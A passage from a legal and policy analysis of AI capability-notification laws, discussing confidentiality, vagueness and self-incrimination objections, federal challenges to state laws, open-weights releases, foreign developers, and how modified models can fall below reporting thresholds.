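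A confidential notice mostly avoids this objection, because information seen by only a few officials remains secret. Under *Monsanto*, however, an agency that promises confidentiality and later publishes the material may have to pay compensation. A law should therefore state from the start which facts officials may publish, such as the number of notices, and keep a model's design and training methods off the notice form.

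xAI argued too that AB 2013 was unconstitutionally vague. That objection could cause more trouble for capability notification than for a data summary, since phrases such as "could materially enable" leave a developer guessing. An agency can reduce the risk with published examples and a way to ask for a ruling, as exporters can.

Self-incrimination is a much weaker objection. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations, so Moran's limits on using reports in court give companies more protection than the Constitution requires. Individual employees still have the privilege, so a law should place the duty on the company and not require a named engineer to confess to a crime.

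### Federal challenges to state laws

There appears to be no federal lawsuit against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 as of early December 2026. President Trump established the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force by executive order in December 2025. The department has already joined one case, intervening two weeks after xAI sued Colorado in April over a law against discrimination by AI systems (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). A senior official called it the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case (Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*).

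The department's own claim, that Colorado's law encourages discrimination, does not obviously apply to reports about cyberattacks or pathogens. Some of xAI's other claims could. It objected to Colorado's disclosure demands as compelled speech, and argued that a state can't regulate AI development outside its borders merely because one resident is affected. A developer in Texas could make much the same arguments against California. California would answer that a dangerous model can harm Californians wherever the company trained it, and that filing a summary is a small burden.

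### Open weights, foreign developers and modified models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so a notice sent on the day of release comes too late to affect the decision. The developer needs to give notice before publication and test the model with its safeguards removed, since users can often remove them cheaply. New dangers may also appear after release. If a hobbyist discovers that an open model can design exploits, the hobbyist has no duty to report it, having not trained the model, and the original developer may never hear of it. One advantage of open models is that government testers can download them without asking permission.

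Notification duties are harder to enforce against foreign developers because fines are harder to collect from them. The EU uses access to its market as leverage and requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on nationality, but California would have trouble penalising a company with no staff, assets or customers there. Foreign law can also conflict with a duty to notify. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require makers of network products to tell the government about flaws within two days, and restrict sharing undisclosed flaws abroad. A Chinese developer that sent the US government a list of flaws its model had found could be breaking Chinese law. A notice that described the model's general capability but omitted the flaws would reduce the conflict.

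Companies that modify another developer's model may not have to report the capabilities they add. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to train it on hacking, which costs about $1.4 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. The extra training is under 6% of the original, far below the one-third at which the EU treats the modifier as a new provider. The total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is also below California's threshold. The original developer may have notified the European Commission months earlier, but its notice would describe the model without the new skill.

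Lowering the one-third threshold would cover this company, but also thousands of harmless ones that adapt models for customer service or translation. A narrower rule could cover anyone who deliberately trains a model for a listed dangerous capability, regardless of compute. Such a company could hardly claim not to know what it was training the model to do, though a company that produced the same capability by accident would have to report it only if it had checked for it.
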